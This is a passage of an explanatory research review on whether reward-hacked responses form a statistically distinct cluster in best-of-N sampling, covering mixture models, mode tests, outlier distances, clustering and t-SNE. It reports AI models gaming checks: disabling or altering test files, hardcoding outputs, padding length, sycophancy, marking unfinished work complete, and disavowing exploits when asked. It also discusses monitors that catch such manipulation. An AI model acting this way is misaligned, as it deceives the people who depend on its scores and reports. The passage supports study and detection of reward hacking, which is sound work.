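# Do reward-hacking responses form a distinct cluster among sampled candidates?

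## What are reward models, best-of-N sampling and reward hacking?

A language model writes text by sampling one token (a word or word fragment) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield many different answers, some much better than others. Developers often score these answers with a second model, called a reward model, which takes the prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. They use this score to pick the best of several answers, or to train the language model to write higher-scoring ones. But reward models make errors, and both uses tend to favor answers that are mistakenly scored too high. Researchers call it reward hacking when an answer gets a high score because of such an error.

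The policy is the language model that writes the answers. Each answer it samples for a prompt is a candidate, and together these form the candidate pool. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that people actually want. The question is whether the candidates that exploit the scoring form a separate group within the pool or lie on a continuum with the good ones.

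### Training a reward model

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, because most people find it easier to say which of two poems or pieces of advice they prefer than to score one from 0 to 100. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which is to add a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal encoding of the prompt and response (a long vector of numbers) into a single score, r.

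The Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probability to the annotators' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points, in which case the adjustment is also stronger.

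The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would not change any prediction. The training data therefore do not fix a zero point, and a score that is high for one prompt may be low for another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from grade-school mathematics, in which an answer that scored 0.15 ranked first among 1,000 candidates for its prompt, while an answer to a different prompt scored 0.31 and ranked 976th.

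The annotators' marks also don't include reasons. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, because length looked like thoroughness or because checking the content was hard work, then a reward model can lower its penalty by scoring longer answers higher. This may do little harm on ordinary answers, since long answers often are more thorough, but it becomes a problem once somebody searches for the highest-scoring answer.

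### Selecting and training with the score

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest such search. As *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the method draws N responses independently from the policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The policy is typically a supervised fine-tuned model, which developers have trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Best-of-N leaves that model unchanged and uses extra computation on each question. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques.

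Reinforcement learning uses the same score to alter the policy itself. Training starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, which writes responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, over many rounds. Most developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximize is

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

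The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that change is penalized. The penalty is large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never write.

Best-of-N can only return a response sampled from the unaltered policy, whereas reinforcement learning can make once-improbable text common. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves much further from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does. A hack that emerges after heavy training may therefore never appear among a few hundred candidates from the original model, so findings about hacked responses from one method do not necessarily apply to those from the other.

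### What counts as reward hacking

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) base their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, on the gap between true and proxy reward. They describe reward hacking as happening when optimization shifts the policy towards outputs that raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues define it similarly for selection methods, as occurring when, past some threshold, stronger selection still raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

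Both definitions describe a process and its averages, but asking whether hacked responses form a cluster requires a definition for single responses. A response is hacked if its high proxy reward comes from an error or loophole in the scoring, and genuine if its proxy reward and true reward are both high. There are at least three kinds of hacked responses, and they look very different from one another.

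Some reward-hacking responses are degenerate, meaning visibly repetitive, off-topic or garbled. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) deliberately attacked a top-ranked reward model, using reinforcement learning with no KL penalty to find nonsense text that scored highly. This text averaged 33.6, compared with 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random strings of tokens, so strangeness alone does not explain the high scores. Milder damage can arise in ordinary training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models that were trained on their own verification of their work and began to insert non-English tokens into otherwise readable stories.

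Other hacked responses read well and score highly because of a bias in the reward model. The classic example is a bias toward longer responses. Wang and colleagues recount evidence that responses grow longer over successive rounds of training, through restatement and elaborate formatting, without becoming more useful. Reward models can also favor flattery. Lambert relates that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Some biases are arbitrary. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, retells OpenAI's account of a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable answers that did not, and the trained models brought up goblins.

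In programming, the score often comes from automated tests instead of a learned reward model, and a reward-hacking response passes the tests without solving the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a small environment where the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and can edit both the solution file and the file that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic solves the original problem. After training, one 7-billion-parameter model hacked 96% of problems, nearly always by disabling the check. A 3-billion-parameter model hacked 61%, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

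### Hacks and honest mistakes

A wrong answer can also score well because the policy made an ordinary mistake that the reward model missed. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows that such mistakes and reward hacking can produce the same score. In a simulated office task, an agent must reconcile six orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Kezendirane scripted three runs. In the first, the agent worked through all six orders but made errors in three. In the second, it did three properly and marked all six complete. In the third, it did three and removed the others from the list. Every run had a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5.

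A counterfactual repair distinguished the two manipulated runs from the honest failure. It undoes the suspected manipulation, leaves everything else unchanged, and recomputes the score. The manipulated runs fell to 0.5, while the honest failure stayed at 1.0. This is a good test because it directly checks whether the score came from the manipulation. But it only works when someone can isolate and undo the manipulation, which is rarely possible in prose.

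Yu and colleagues found a wrong answer to a math problem at the top of their 1,000 candidates. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The answer correctly works out David's 100 pounds, but then halves David's figure instead of Sarah's and arrives at 50. The correct answer is 100. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking because, in their view, the detailed, step-by-step form earned the score despite the wrong result. They may well be right about the reward model, but a careless student could have written the same text. Nobody can remove its wordiness the way one can restore a deleted order, because it runs through the whole answer.

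Intent can help distinguish reward hacking from simple confusion, but mostly not in best-of-N sampling. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code and disavowed such strategies when asked, which makes confusion an unlikely explanation. In best-of-N sampling, a policy that was never trained against the reward model has had no contact with the score. It generates varied answers, and the exploitation happens when the selection step returns one that the reward model overrates. Even visible tampering can be hard to classify. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, points out that a model which "fixes" the test file of an ambiguous problem so that every correct output passes may be doing something desirable.

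In practice, most experiments use the gap between the two rewards to label responses as hacked. How well that works depends on the setting. In Countdown-Code, the original check rejects wrong sums, so a wrong sum that passes is strong evidence of tampering. With a learned reward model, the same rule also labels as hacked every honest mistake that the model fails to penalize. "Hacked" answers may then appear scattered among ordinary ones partly because some of them are ordinary errors.

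### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how long a train takes if it leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. The correct answer is 2 hours 15 minutes. The policy samples six candidates. The numbers below are invented. The true reward is the score that a careful reader who checked the arithmetic would give, on the same scale as the proxy.

| Candidate | Response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
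| A | Correct answer, no working | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| B | Correct answer, two clear lines of working | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| C | Praise for the question, four headed sections, a confident "3 hours 15 minutes" | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| D | Short working that computes 1705 − 1450 = 255 and concludes "2 hours 55 minutes" | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| E | "This answer is correct and complete", forty times over | 2.9 | −4.0 |
| F | A remark about railway history | −0.8 | −1.0 |

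Best-of-6 returns C. Its lead of 0.8 over B means that, by the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator would prefer C. On the true rewards, a careful reader would prefer B about 97% of the time. Had the policy drawn only A and B, the same procedure would have returned B, the best answer of the six; the larger pool made the result worse. (Quality often falls in this way as N grows large.)

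Candidates C and E are both reward hacks, but C is plausible and E is degenerate. Removing only C would lead to a worse result because E would be selected next. B is selected only if both are removed. D is an honest mistake that treats clock times as ordinary numbers, and the reward model scored it nearly as high as B because of its tidy layout. A label based on the gap alone would group D with C and E, although D is more like B in almost everything except the result.

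### Why a separate group would matter

If hacked candidates are separate from genuine ones, with few answers in between, a safeguard could find the hacked group and remove it before selection while losing few good answers. It might do this without labelled examples of hacking, which would help against new kinds of hacks. However, "separate" has several statistical meanings, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

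If there is no clear gap between hacked answers and genuine ones, any cut-off will misclassify some answers. For example, many answers fall between thorough and padded because they are only somewhat too long. A filter strict enough to remove the padded answers will also discard some that needed their length, while a looser filter will keep those but let more hacks through.

Kezendirane found this kind of trade-off with small language models that read records of an agent's work and flagged suspected manipulation. With one set of instructions, an 8-billion-parameter monitor caught 13 of 14 attempts at manipulation but wrongly flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another set, it flagged none of the honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 attempts in the same records and wrongly flagged one honest failure. With only 14 attempts, these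 figures are rough, but they suggest that the trade-off was partly due to the monitor's limitations, and that a poor trade-off is weak evidence that hacked and honest work really overlap.

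## What would make hacked responses a distinct cluster, and how is that tested?

Researchers can mean four different things when they call hacked responses distinct:

- Hacked responses form a second mode. A plot of every candidate's value on one score, such as proxy reward or length, has a separate peak where the hacked responses lie.
- They are outliers. They would be very improbable under some reference distribution, such as the policy's ordinary answers.
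- They are separable. A classifier that has learned from labelled examples can tell them from genuine responses.
- They form a cluster. They lie in a dense group with a sparser region around it, which an algorithm can find without labels.

The differences matter for safeguards because a classifier needs labelled hacks, an outlier test needs only examples of ordinary responses, and a clustering algorithm needs neither. But an outlier or a cluster may be unrelated to hacking.

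### Why one kind of distinctness does not guarantee another

A group of responses can be outliers, be separable, or form a cluster, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Three invented candidate pools each illustrate one of these cases.

Suppose the reference distribution consists of textbook answers written by people. A chatbot's answers may all be far from it because they have headings and a cheerful tone. Both the hacked and the genuine responses are then outliers. If the two are thoroughly mixed, there is no gap between them and no classifier can tell them apart.

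Suppose padding makes up from 0 to 40% of a response, with every level equally common, and careful readers count a response as hacked when padding exceeds 30%. A classifier that measures padding can separate the hacked responses from the rest perfectly. But there is no gap at 30%, and responses with 35% padding are as common as those with 5%, so the hacked responses are neither a cluster nor outliers in the pool.

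Finally, suppose the candidates fall into two clearly separated groups, one with headed sections and one in plain paragraphs. The headed group contains all the hacked responses and 90% of the genuine ones, and the two kinds look alike within it. A clustering algorithm would find the headed group easily, but a detector based on membership in it would have an AUC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing. Headed responses are also too common in this pool to stand out as outliers. A classifier could separate hacked responses if they had a cluster to themselves, but checking that a cluster contains only hacked responses requires labels.

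### Describing the pool as a mixture

The usual mathematical description of a pool with two groups is a two-component mixture model. For a feature x, such as length or a score, the density of the whole pool is

f(x) = (1 − π) g(x) + π h(x)

Here g is the distribution of the feature among genuine responses, h is its distribution among hacked responses, and π is the base rate, the share of responses that are hacked. This leaves out responses that are neither, such as low-scoring failures. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, describes an equivalent process of picking a group with probability equal to its share, then drawing a value from that group's distribution.

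If g, h and π are known, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that a candidate with value x is hacked:

P(hacked | x) = π h(x) / [(1 − π) g(x) + π h(x)]

In practice they are unknown, and so are the labels. This is a circular problem. Anyone who knew which candidates were hacked could easily estimate each group's average and spread, and anyone who knew the averages, spreads and shares could work out which candidates were probably hacked. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave a general solution, called expectation-maximization or EM. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

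1. The expectation step uses the current estimates to compute each candidate's posterior probability of being hacked, rᵢ.
2. The maximization step re-estimates the groups, counting each candidate partly towards both. The new π is the average of the rᵢ. The new hacked mean is Σ rᵢxᵢ / Σ rᵢ, and the hacked spread uses the same weights. The genuine group uses the weights 1 − rᵢ.

A candidate with a 0.65 posterior probability of being hacked counts as 65% of a hacked response and 35% of a genuine one. Dempster and colleagues proved that no round of EM lowers the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data. EM can still settle on a poor solution, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

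The method always returns the number of components the analyst requested, whether or not they are real groups. Green recounts that in 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed a lopsided distribution of body proportions in female shore crabs and speculated that the population was diverging into two types. Karl Pearson then fitted two normal (bell-shaped) curves to the measurements, an early use of mixtures. But two curves can also be a convenient way to describe a single lopsided distribution, and Green warns that it is tempting to interpret the components as groups even then. Likewise, two components fitted to a lopsided distribution of reward scores may not be separate groups of responses.

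### When two groups make only one peak

Two groups with different means can still form a single peak when combined. If the groups are the same size and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the combined density has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, credit this rule to a 1904 paper by Helguerro and give a short proof. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upward at the midpoint between them, so their sum has a dip there. If the means are closer, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, which is then the single peak.

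Schilling and colleagues found that the combined distribution of men's and women's heights has one peak in US survey data on people in their twenties, although textbooks often use it as an example of a distribution with two. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The gap of 5.2 inches is less than two standard deviations, which is too small to produce a second peak.

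Hacked responses are often a small minority, which makes a second peak even less likely. Suppose 2% of candidates are hacked, and some feature has a mean of 0 among genuine responses and 3 among hacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The AUC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By usual standards, the feature is an excellent detector. The table shows how many of 10,000 candidates to expect in a band 0.1 wide around each value.

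| Feature value | Genuine | Hacked | Total | Chance that a candidate here is hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 391 | 0.1 | 391 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 237 | 1.1 | 238 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 53 | 4.8 | 58 | 8% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 12 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5 | 97% |

The total falls all the way from 0 to 4, with no second peak at 3, where hacked responses are most common. They only thicken the tail because genuine responses outnumber them 49 to 1. The AUC is still high because it compares one random hacked response with one random genuine response, so this ratio doesn't affect it.

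The posterior probability that a response is hacked passes 50% at a feature value of about 2.8. A filter that removed everything above this value would remove 116 of the 200 hacked responses and 25 of the 9,800 genuine ones. So the feature is useful even though looking for a gap would not reveal the hacked group.

*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) extended the rule to any number of features and to groups of unequal size. When both groups have the same spread and correlations, there are two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart and the smaller group is large enough. By the paper's formula, a group three standard deviations away needs to make up about 19% of the pool to form its own peak, while a group that makes up only 2% needs to be about 3.9 standard deviations away.

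The number of peaks in a density is an unreliable count of groups because it can be too low or too high. Ray and Lindsay fitted three components to measurements of Egyptian skulls from three historical periods, and the combined density had a single peak. They also show that with two features, if one group is long and flat and the other is tall and narrow, a third peak can appear where the groups cross. *Bounds on the Number of Modes of a Gaussian Mixture Density* (2026) recounts a later proof that a mixture of two normal components in d dimensions can have as many as d + 1 peaks.

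### Testing for a second component or a second peak

One common approach is to fit a single normal distribution and a two-component mixture to the same data and compare them. The mixture always fits at least as well, because it has more parameters to adjust, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which comes from Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, is

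BIC = m ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where m is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the highest likelihood that the model can reach. Lower is better. A single normal distribution has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. Two normal components have five, since there are two of each plus the share π. With 1,000 candidates, the mixture must raise ln(L) by more than about 10.4 to have the lower BIC.

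This comparison can detect a group that has no peak of its own. In the 2% example, the mixture's advantage in ln(L) averages about 0.016 per candidate, which is enough to outweigh the penalty once there are roughly 600 candidates, about 12 of them hacked. But BIC compares only these two descriptions, and one normal curve also fits a single population with a long right tail poorly, so two curves would have the better BIC there too.

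More data do not solve this problem. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow. The model keeps adding components to compensate for the wrong shape. On two gene-expression datasets, the estimated number rose as they included more data. Their proof concerns full Bayesian analysis and doesn't directly cover BIC, but Schwarz derived BIC as a large-sample approximation to a Bayesian comparison, so BIC probably has a similar weakness. A lower BIC for two components is therefore only weak evidence that there are two kinds of response, though it is good evidence that the data are not exactly normal.

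The dip test checks for more than one peak without assuming normal components. In *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) compare the sample's cumulative distribution, the curve showing what fraction of values lie below each point, with that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. To judge whether the dip is larger than chance would produce, they compare it with dips in samples from a uniform (flat) distribution, which is the hardest single-peaked case to tell from two peaks in large samples.

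A formal test is better than judging a histogram by eye. Schilling and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 12 histograms, each of 50 random values from a single normal distribution. A reader could reasonably have seen two peaks in about eight of them.

But the dip test often misses real groups. Maechler, who wrote a version for the R programming language, gives an example with two groups of 50 values whose means are three standard deviations apart, and the result is usually not statistically significant. In the 2% example, there is only one peak, so the test should find nothing however large the sample. A non-significant dip therefore does not show that hacked responses are absent or hard to separate.

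A significant dip can also be misleading. A reward model's zero point can differ between prompts, so pooling raw scores from an easy and a hard prompt may produce two peaks without any hacking. Analysts can avoid this by testing each prompt separately or by subtracting each prompt's average score before pooling.

### Measuring distance from a reference distribution

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a response is when there are several features at once. If the reference distribution has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread of each feature and how the features vary together, the squared distance of a response x is

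D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose length and the number of distinct points made have a correlation of 0.8 among ordinary answers. An answer two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 4.4. An equally long answer that is two standard deviations below average in points made has a D² of 40. The two answers are equally extreme on each feature alone, but long answers with few points are much rarer than long answers with many.

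If the reference distribution is normal with p features, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which provides a cut-off. With two features, only 1% of reference responses have a D² above 9.2, so a test using that cut-off would flag the long, empty answer and pass the long, full one. Researchers have applied this kind of test to the internal representations of reward models.

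The test is designed to flag 1% of ordinary responses, but this rate is only right if the reference distribution is normal. If the distribution has heavier tails, the test will flag many more. Even at the 1% rate, a few flagged candidates are not evidence of hacking. An unusually good answer may also be an outlier.

Adding features can hide a real difference. Suppose hacked responses are shifted by three standard deviations in one direction, as in the 2% example, but the representation has 1,000 dimensions and nobody knows which direction matters. For ordinary responses, D² averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the shift adds only 9 on average. The AUC falls from 0.98 to about 0.56 for the same shift. A classifier with enough labelled examples could learn the right direction, so hacked responses may still be highly separable when an outlier test fails. The standard estimate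 of a 1,000-dimensional covariance matrix also cannot be inverted with 1,000 or fewer reference responses.

Including hacked responses in the reference can reverse the result. If half of a pool is hacked, with genuine responses centered at −3 and hacked responses at 3, each group with a standard deviation of 1, the pool has two clear clusters. But the whole pool has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a typical hacked response is less than one standard deviation from the mean. The response closest to the mean would be one in the nearly empty middle.

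### Looking for clusters without labels

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means, which some researchers have used on language-model gradients. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centers among the data. It assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

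K-means returns k groups whether or not they exist. With k = 2 and a single normal distribution, it splits the data at the middle and puts the centers 1.6 standard deviations apart. The variance within the groups is then 64% lower than in the whole dataset, which can look impressive. In the 2% example, k-means would also split the data near the middle of the genuine responses. The upper group would contain nearly all the hacked responses, but 96% of its members would be genuine. This happens because k-means minimizes the average squared distance to the centers, and dividing a large group usually reduces that distance more than isolating a small one.

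Density-based clustering doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance. DBSCAN, a typical method, finds points with at least a minimum number of neighbors within a chosen radius. It joins neighboring dense points into clusters and labels isolated points as noise. It can find small or oddly shaped groups, and it can return a single cluster when there are no gaps. But the result depends on the radius and the minimum number of neighbors. A small radius may split one group into fragments or label rare hacks as noise, while a large one may merge hacks with genuine responses. In the 2% example, no setting would find a gap because none exists.

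High-dimensional data are difficult for both methods because the distances between points become nearly equal. With 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary responses are typically about 44.7 apart, give or take 1. Shifting one of them by 3 on a single feature raises the typical distance only to 44.8.

Many papers present clusters in two-dimensional pictures made with t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbors together. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbors the method uses for each point. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the original data.

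But a similar picture can come from data without such clusters. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) applied t-SNE to 500 points from a single normal distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters. Low perplexity often causes this, and they recommend comparing several settings.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that even a perfectly clustered t-SNE picture can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. Adding the same constant to the squared distance between every pair of points does not change the picture. A large enough constant makes all the distances almost equal, so the clusters nearly vanish from the data, but the picture can still show wide gaps between them.

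t-SNE plots can also hide rare groups. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers in the original data, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Principal component analysis, a simpler method that projects data onto the directions of greatest variation, kept them mostly separate. Hacked responses could be mixed in with the others in the same way, so analysts should measure separation in the original data, whether or not the plot shows a gap.

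### What a sound test needs

The labels that mark responses as hacked must not depend on the features under test. If annotators label responses as hacked partly because they are long, length will separate hacked from genuine responses almost automatically. The same problem arises when researchers define hacked responses as those with high proxy reward and low true reward, and then report that proxy reward separates them from the rest of the pool. Comparing them only with genuine responses that have similar proxy rewards would be more informative.

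A test of separability needs data that the classifier has not seen. With 1,000 features and 100 responses, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Candidates for the same prompt share a topic and much of their wording, so it is better to hold out all the responses to a prompt than single responses. A stricter test is to hold out a whole kind of hack, which shows whether the classifier can recognize hacks unlike those it was trained on.

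Any claim that a response is an outlier should specify the reference distribution, because a response may be unusual compared with human answers but typical of the policy, or unusual among the policy's answers overall but ordinary for that prompt. A test should also estimate the reference mean and covariance from one set of responses and check the false-alarm rate on another.

Finally, the sample must contain enough hacked responses to estimate the detection rate precisely. At a base rate of 2%, 500 candidates contain about 10. If a detector catches 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Getting 100 hacked responses would take about 5,000 candidates.

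Researchers often save effort by building a dataset that is half hacked and half genuine responses. This works for estimating AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, but it can create peaks and clusters that the real pool lacks. In the 2% example, a 50–50 mix of the same two kinds of response would produce two clear peaks. Claims about peaks and clusters therefore need data with the same base rate as actual sampling.

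## Do hacked and genuine responses separate in the reward score?

In most published data, hacked and genuine responses do not separate in the reward score. The scores of many answers to one prompt often form two peaks, but the lower peak probably consists of answers that the reward model scores as failures. A hacked response has a high score by definition, so it falls in the upper peak with the genuine ones. The main exception is tasks scored on a quantity with a physical limit, such as a program's run time, where a hack can produce a score that no genuine solution could reach.

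### Two peaks for each prompt

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, sampled 1,024 responses from an 8-billion-parameter language model to each of nine random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They scored the responses with a reward model from the same family and fitted a two-component normal mixture to each problem's scores. They report that the scores consistently formed two peaks with different means and spreads, and did so with all three reward models they used.

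They suspect that Bradley-Terry training causes the peaks, because it pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. This is plausible for mathematics, where most answers are either right or wrong, but they did not test it. Their evidence for two peaks is histograms with fitted curves, and they did not run a dip test or compare the fit with that of a single component. They did examine each problem separately, which rules out false peaks from pooling easy and hard prompts.

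If this explanation is right, the upper peak contains responses that the reward model scores like preferred ones, and the lower peak contains those it scores like rejected ones. Hacked responses would then share the upper peak with genuine ones. Responses in the lower peak would do little harm, since best-of-N would rarely select them.

Faria and Smith do not check how the peaks relate to correctness, but another of their results shows that the highest-scoring answers are not reliably correct. With the same policy and 1,024 candidates per problem, choosing the highest-scoring answer (best-of-N) got 74.3% of GSM8K problems right, while choosing the most common final answer got 86.3% right. So on at least 12% of problems, the highest-scoring answer was wrong even though the most common one was right.

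### Where wrong answers score

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 responses per problem and compared the scores of correct and wrong answers. They report averages and variances for each reward model on three pairings of a policy with a mathematics dataset, making 18 combinations. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16.

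On GSM8K, one reward model gave correct answers an average score of 0.42 (standard deviation 0.61) and wrong answers an average of −0.86 (standard deviation 1.14). If both distributions were normal, about 13% of wrong answers would outscore the average correct one. Under the same assumption, a random correct answer would outscore a random wrong one between 67% and 90% of the time, depending on the combination.

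In at least 15 of the 18 combinations, two normal curves with the reported means and variances would merge into a single peak, whatever the proportion of hacked to genuine responses. This is consistent with the two peaks that Faria and Smith saw, because averaging over many problems could hide separate peaks within each one.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports the same overlap within single GSM8K prompts, where a notable share of correct responses scored below wrong ones. The researchers wanted test pairs on which the reward model's ranking matched the answer key, so they kept only pairs in which the correct response led by at least 2 points. This filter was reasonable for their purpose, but it removes every pair in which the wrong response scored higher, so the filtered pairs show no overlap.

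Yano and colleagues also suggest treating the higher of the two fitted components as correct answers and the lower as wrong answers when no labels are available. In support, they report that wrong answers had the higher average score in only 11% of cases. This compares only the averages of the labelled groups, so the upper component could still contain many wrong answers. Neither paper reports how many wrong answers fall in the upper peak, which would be the most relevant figure here.

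### How the chance of a hack changes with the score

An invented example shows how reward scores can have two peaks without the hacked responses forming a peak of their own. Suppose 10,000 candidates consist of 4,000 failures with an average score of −2, 5,800 genuine responses with an average of 2, and 200 hacked responses with an average of 3. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the expected number of candidates in a band 0.1 wide around each score. The last column repeats the calculation with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the hacked group.

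| Score | Failed | Genuine | Hacked | Chance of a hack | Chance if hacked scores vary half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 160 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 22 | 31 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 231 | 4.8 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.0 | 140 | 8.0 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0 | 31 | 4.8 | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 30% | 0.2% |

The pool's reward scores have clear peaks near −2 and 2, but hacked responses don't form either one. With equal spreads, the chance that a response is hacked rises steadily with the score, but even at 5 most candidates are genuine. Filtering out everything above 5 would remove about 5 of the 200 hacked responses and 8 genuine ones.

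With the narrower spread, the chance of a hack is highest near a score of 3 and then falls almost to zero, so the highest-scoring responses are the least likely to be hacks. If hacked and genuine scores had the same mean and spread, the chance would be about 3% throughout the upper peak. A high score is therefore a warning sign only when hacked scores extend further up than genuine ones, and we can't tell whether they do from the existence of two peaks.

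### Hacked and genuine responses with the same score

The reward scores of hacked and genuine responses will inevitably overlap somewhat. A hack is selected or reinforced in training only if it scores about as well as the best genuine answers, and hacks that score lower do little harm.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared high-scoring hacked and genuine responses in three settings: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code gaming, such as hardcoding a test's expected outputs. They counted the responses that scored above 0.85.

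| Setting | Genuine | Hacked | Share hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Length bias | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

They say the score provides little information in this range because hacked and genuine responses overlap heavily. The counts mainly show how common hacking was among high-scoring responses. Two genuine responses are too few to show where genuine code usually scores, and a rule that rejected all code scoring above 0.85 would have made only two mistakes. The experiments also used reinforcement learning against the reward model, so the shares don't estimate how common hacking is in best-of-N sampling.

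A larger test used 500 genuine and 500 hacked responses, all with reward scores above 0.85. The genuine responses averaged 0.91 and the hacked ones 0.89, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the way they selected responses made these averages similar. GPT-4, given only the text, rated the genuine responses 0.78 on average and the hacked ones 0.34. A classifier called the Auditor, which uses the reward model's internal representation of a response, gave the genuine responses an average of 0.89 and the hacked ones 0.21.

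The reward score compresses the thousands of numbers in a representation into one, so responses with different representations can get the same score. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one reflecting correctness and the other length, and the reward is their sum. A rejected response is at (0, 0), a correct one at (2, 0), and a long, wrong one at (0, 2). The last two both score 2, but they lie in different directions from the rejected response.

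### How much of the separation comes from the method?

Beigi and colleagues use this idea to define a preference direction. For each prompt, they draw an arrow from the representation of a rejected response in the preference data to that of the preferred response. They draw a second arrow from the rejected response to the response being tested. The alignment, C, is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Beigi and colleagues report that genuine and hacked responses separate clearly by alignment in a plot of high-scoring responses.

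Their labelling method has a circularity problem. The Auditor's genuine training examples are the preferred responses, checked against a separate quality measure for each task. But a preferred response always has an alignment of 1, because it defines the direction.

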